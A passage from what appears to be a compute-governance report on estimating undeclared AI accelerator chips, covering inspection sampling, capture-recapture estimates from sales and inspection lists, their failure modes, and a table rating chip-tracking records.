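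The calculation assumes that an inspector recognises a false entry on seeing it. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a report that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. Inspectors who sampled by serial number would pass such a site every time unless they also tested the keys inside the chips. The operator must not learn in advance which chips the inspectors will pick, and visits to different sites should be close enough in time that nobody can show the same chip twice.

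The most serious weakness is that the list of chips may be incomplete, since an undeclared chip cannot be selected for checking. A production list from the chipmaker solves this problem only if the chipmaker has not falsified it. A state that can order its own chipmaker to delete 50,000 serial numbers will pass whether the check covers 299 chips or 299,000.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

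Two incomplete lists of chips can provide an estimate of how many chips are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that sales files for one country give the serial numbers of 60,000 accelerators, site inspections give 40,000, and 30,000 are on both lists. The inspections found 40,000 chips, and the sales files contained 75% of them. If the sales files contain the same share of all chips, the country has:

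60,000 ÷ 0.75 = 80,000

The two lists together contain 60,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 70,000 different chips, so about 10,000 are on neither.

This estimate is less precise than it looks, because chips enter the lists in groups. If each site holds 1,000 chips, the evidence is 60 sites on one list, 40 on the other and 30 on both. The estimate is still 80 sites, but its standard error is about five. Anywhere from zero to 20 sites could plausibly be missing from both lists.

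The method also needs the lists to be independent, meaning that a chip's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. Shipping records often break this condition. A large public data centre is easy to find in sales files and easy to inspect, while a hidden one is likely to be missing from both lists. If the country in the example also had 20,000 chips that neither method could reach, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 80,000. In that case, 30,000 chips would be missing from both lists, not the estimated 10,000.

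Lists that cover different things cause the opposite error. A file of NVIDIA's sales and a list of sites full of Huawei chips would have almost no overlap, and the formula would give an absurdly large total. Poor matching has a similar effect. If inspectors recorded UUIDs and the sales files serial numbers, and 10% of the true matches went unnoticed, the overlap would fall to 27,000:

60,000 × 40,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 88,900

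The lists would then seem to contain 73,000 different chips, and the estimate of missing ones would rise from 10,000 to about 15,900.

Epoch AI's evidence on smuggling shows how much the overlap matters in practice. One list has cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, about 157,000 in all. The other has sales on the Chinese black market, about 33,000. Five cases with roughly 9,300 chips are on both. Used naively, the formula gives 564,000 smuggled chips:

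157,000 × 33,300 ÷ 9,300 ≈ 562,000

The small difference comes from rounding. But some or all of about 24,000 of the black-market chips may also have come from cases on the first list. If all of them did, the overlap would be complete and the estimate would fall to 157,000. The five shared cases were also not found independently, since the same reporting often covered both ends of the trade. Epoch AI sensibly avoids the formula and averages a separate estimate from each list.

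A state that falsifies records can defeat this method as easily as it can defeat sampling. If it removes a secret site from both the sales files and the list of places to inspect, the remaining chip records overlap well and the estimate of missing chips falls. The obvious defence is to use at least one list that the state can't edit, such as another country's customs entries or a foreign supplier's records of memory shipments.

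### The records compared

The table rates how useful each kind of record is for a baseline. The completeness ratings assume that an investigator could collect every record of that kind worldwide. The ratings are judgements, and several would change with the country. For example, inspectors can use the EU's energy reports in Europe but not in Malaysia.

| Record | Completeness | Granularity | Durability | Access |
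|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' and server builders' sales files | High, except for chips that designers keep | High: serial number and first buyer | Medium: five years for US exports | Low: companies, and governments that demand them |
| Distributors' and resellers' files | Low | Medium: server and delivery address | Low: small sellers close or discard files | Low: many companies and legal systems |
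| Warranty and repair files | Very low | High: serial number, sometimes slot | Unknown | Low: vendor and customer |
| Operators' inventory logs | High | High: serial number and rack | Low: rarely a legal duty to keep them | Low: operator only |
| Export licence files | Low | Medium: model and end user | Medium: at least five years | Low: government, with some reports to Congress |
| US export declarations | Low: only goods leaving the US | Medium: shipment, often without the model | Medium: five years | Low: three US agencies |
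| Customs entries | Medium: legal border crossings | Medium: importer, code and value | Medium: three to five years | Low: importer and customs |
| Trade statistics | Medium: legal border crossings | Low: country, month and code | High: decades | High: public |
| Commercial shipment databases | Low and uneven | Medium: sometimes model and buyer | Medium: depends on the vendor | Medium: anyone who pays |
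| Chipmakers' financial reports | High for listed sellers | Low: dollars by region and customer type | High: permanent | High: public |
| Operators' capital spending | Medium: listed companies | Very low: dollars by company | High: permanent | High: public |
| Operators' site announcements | Low: 10% to 20% of chips in one dataset | High: often model, number and site | Low: companies can delete them | High: public |
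| Cloud-region lists | Medium, without quantities | Low: model and region | Low: providers overwrite them | High: public |
| Permits and satellite images | Medium: about 46% of computing power | Medium: site and power, seldom the model | High for images, uneven for permits | High in the US, lower elsewhere |
| EU data-centre energy reports | Low: EU only | Medium: site and power, no chips | Uncertain: began in 2024 | Low: the public sees only totals |
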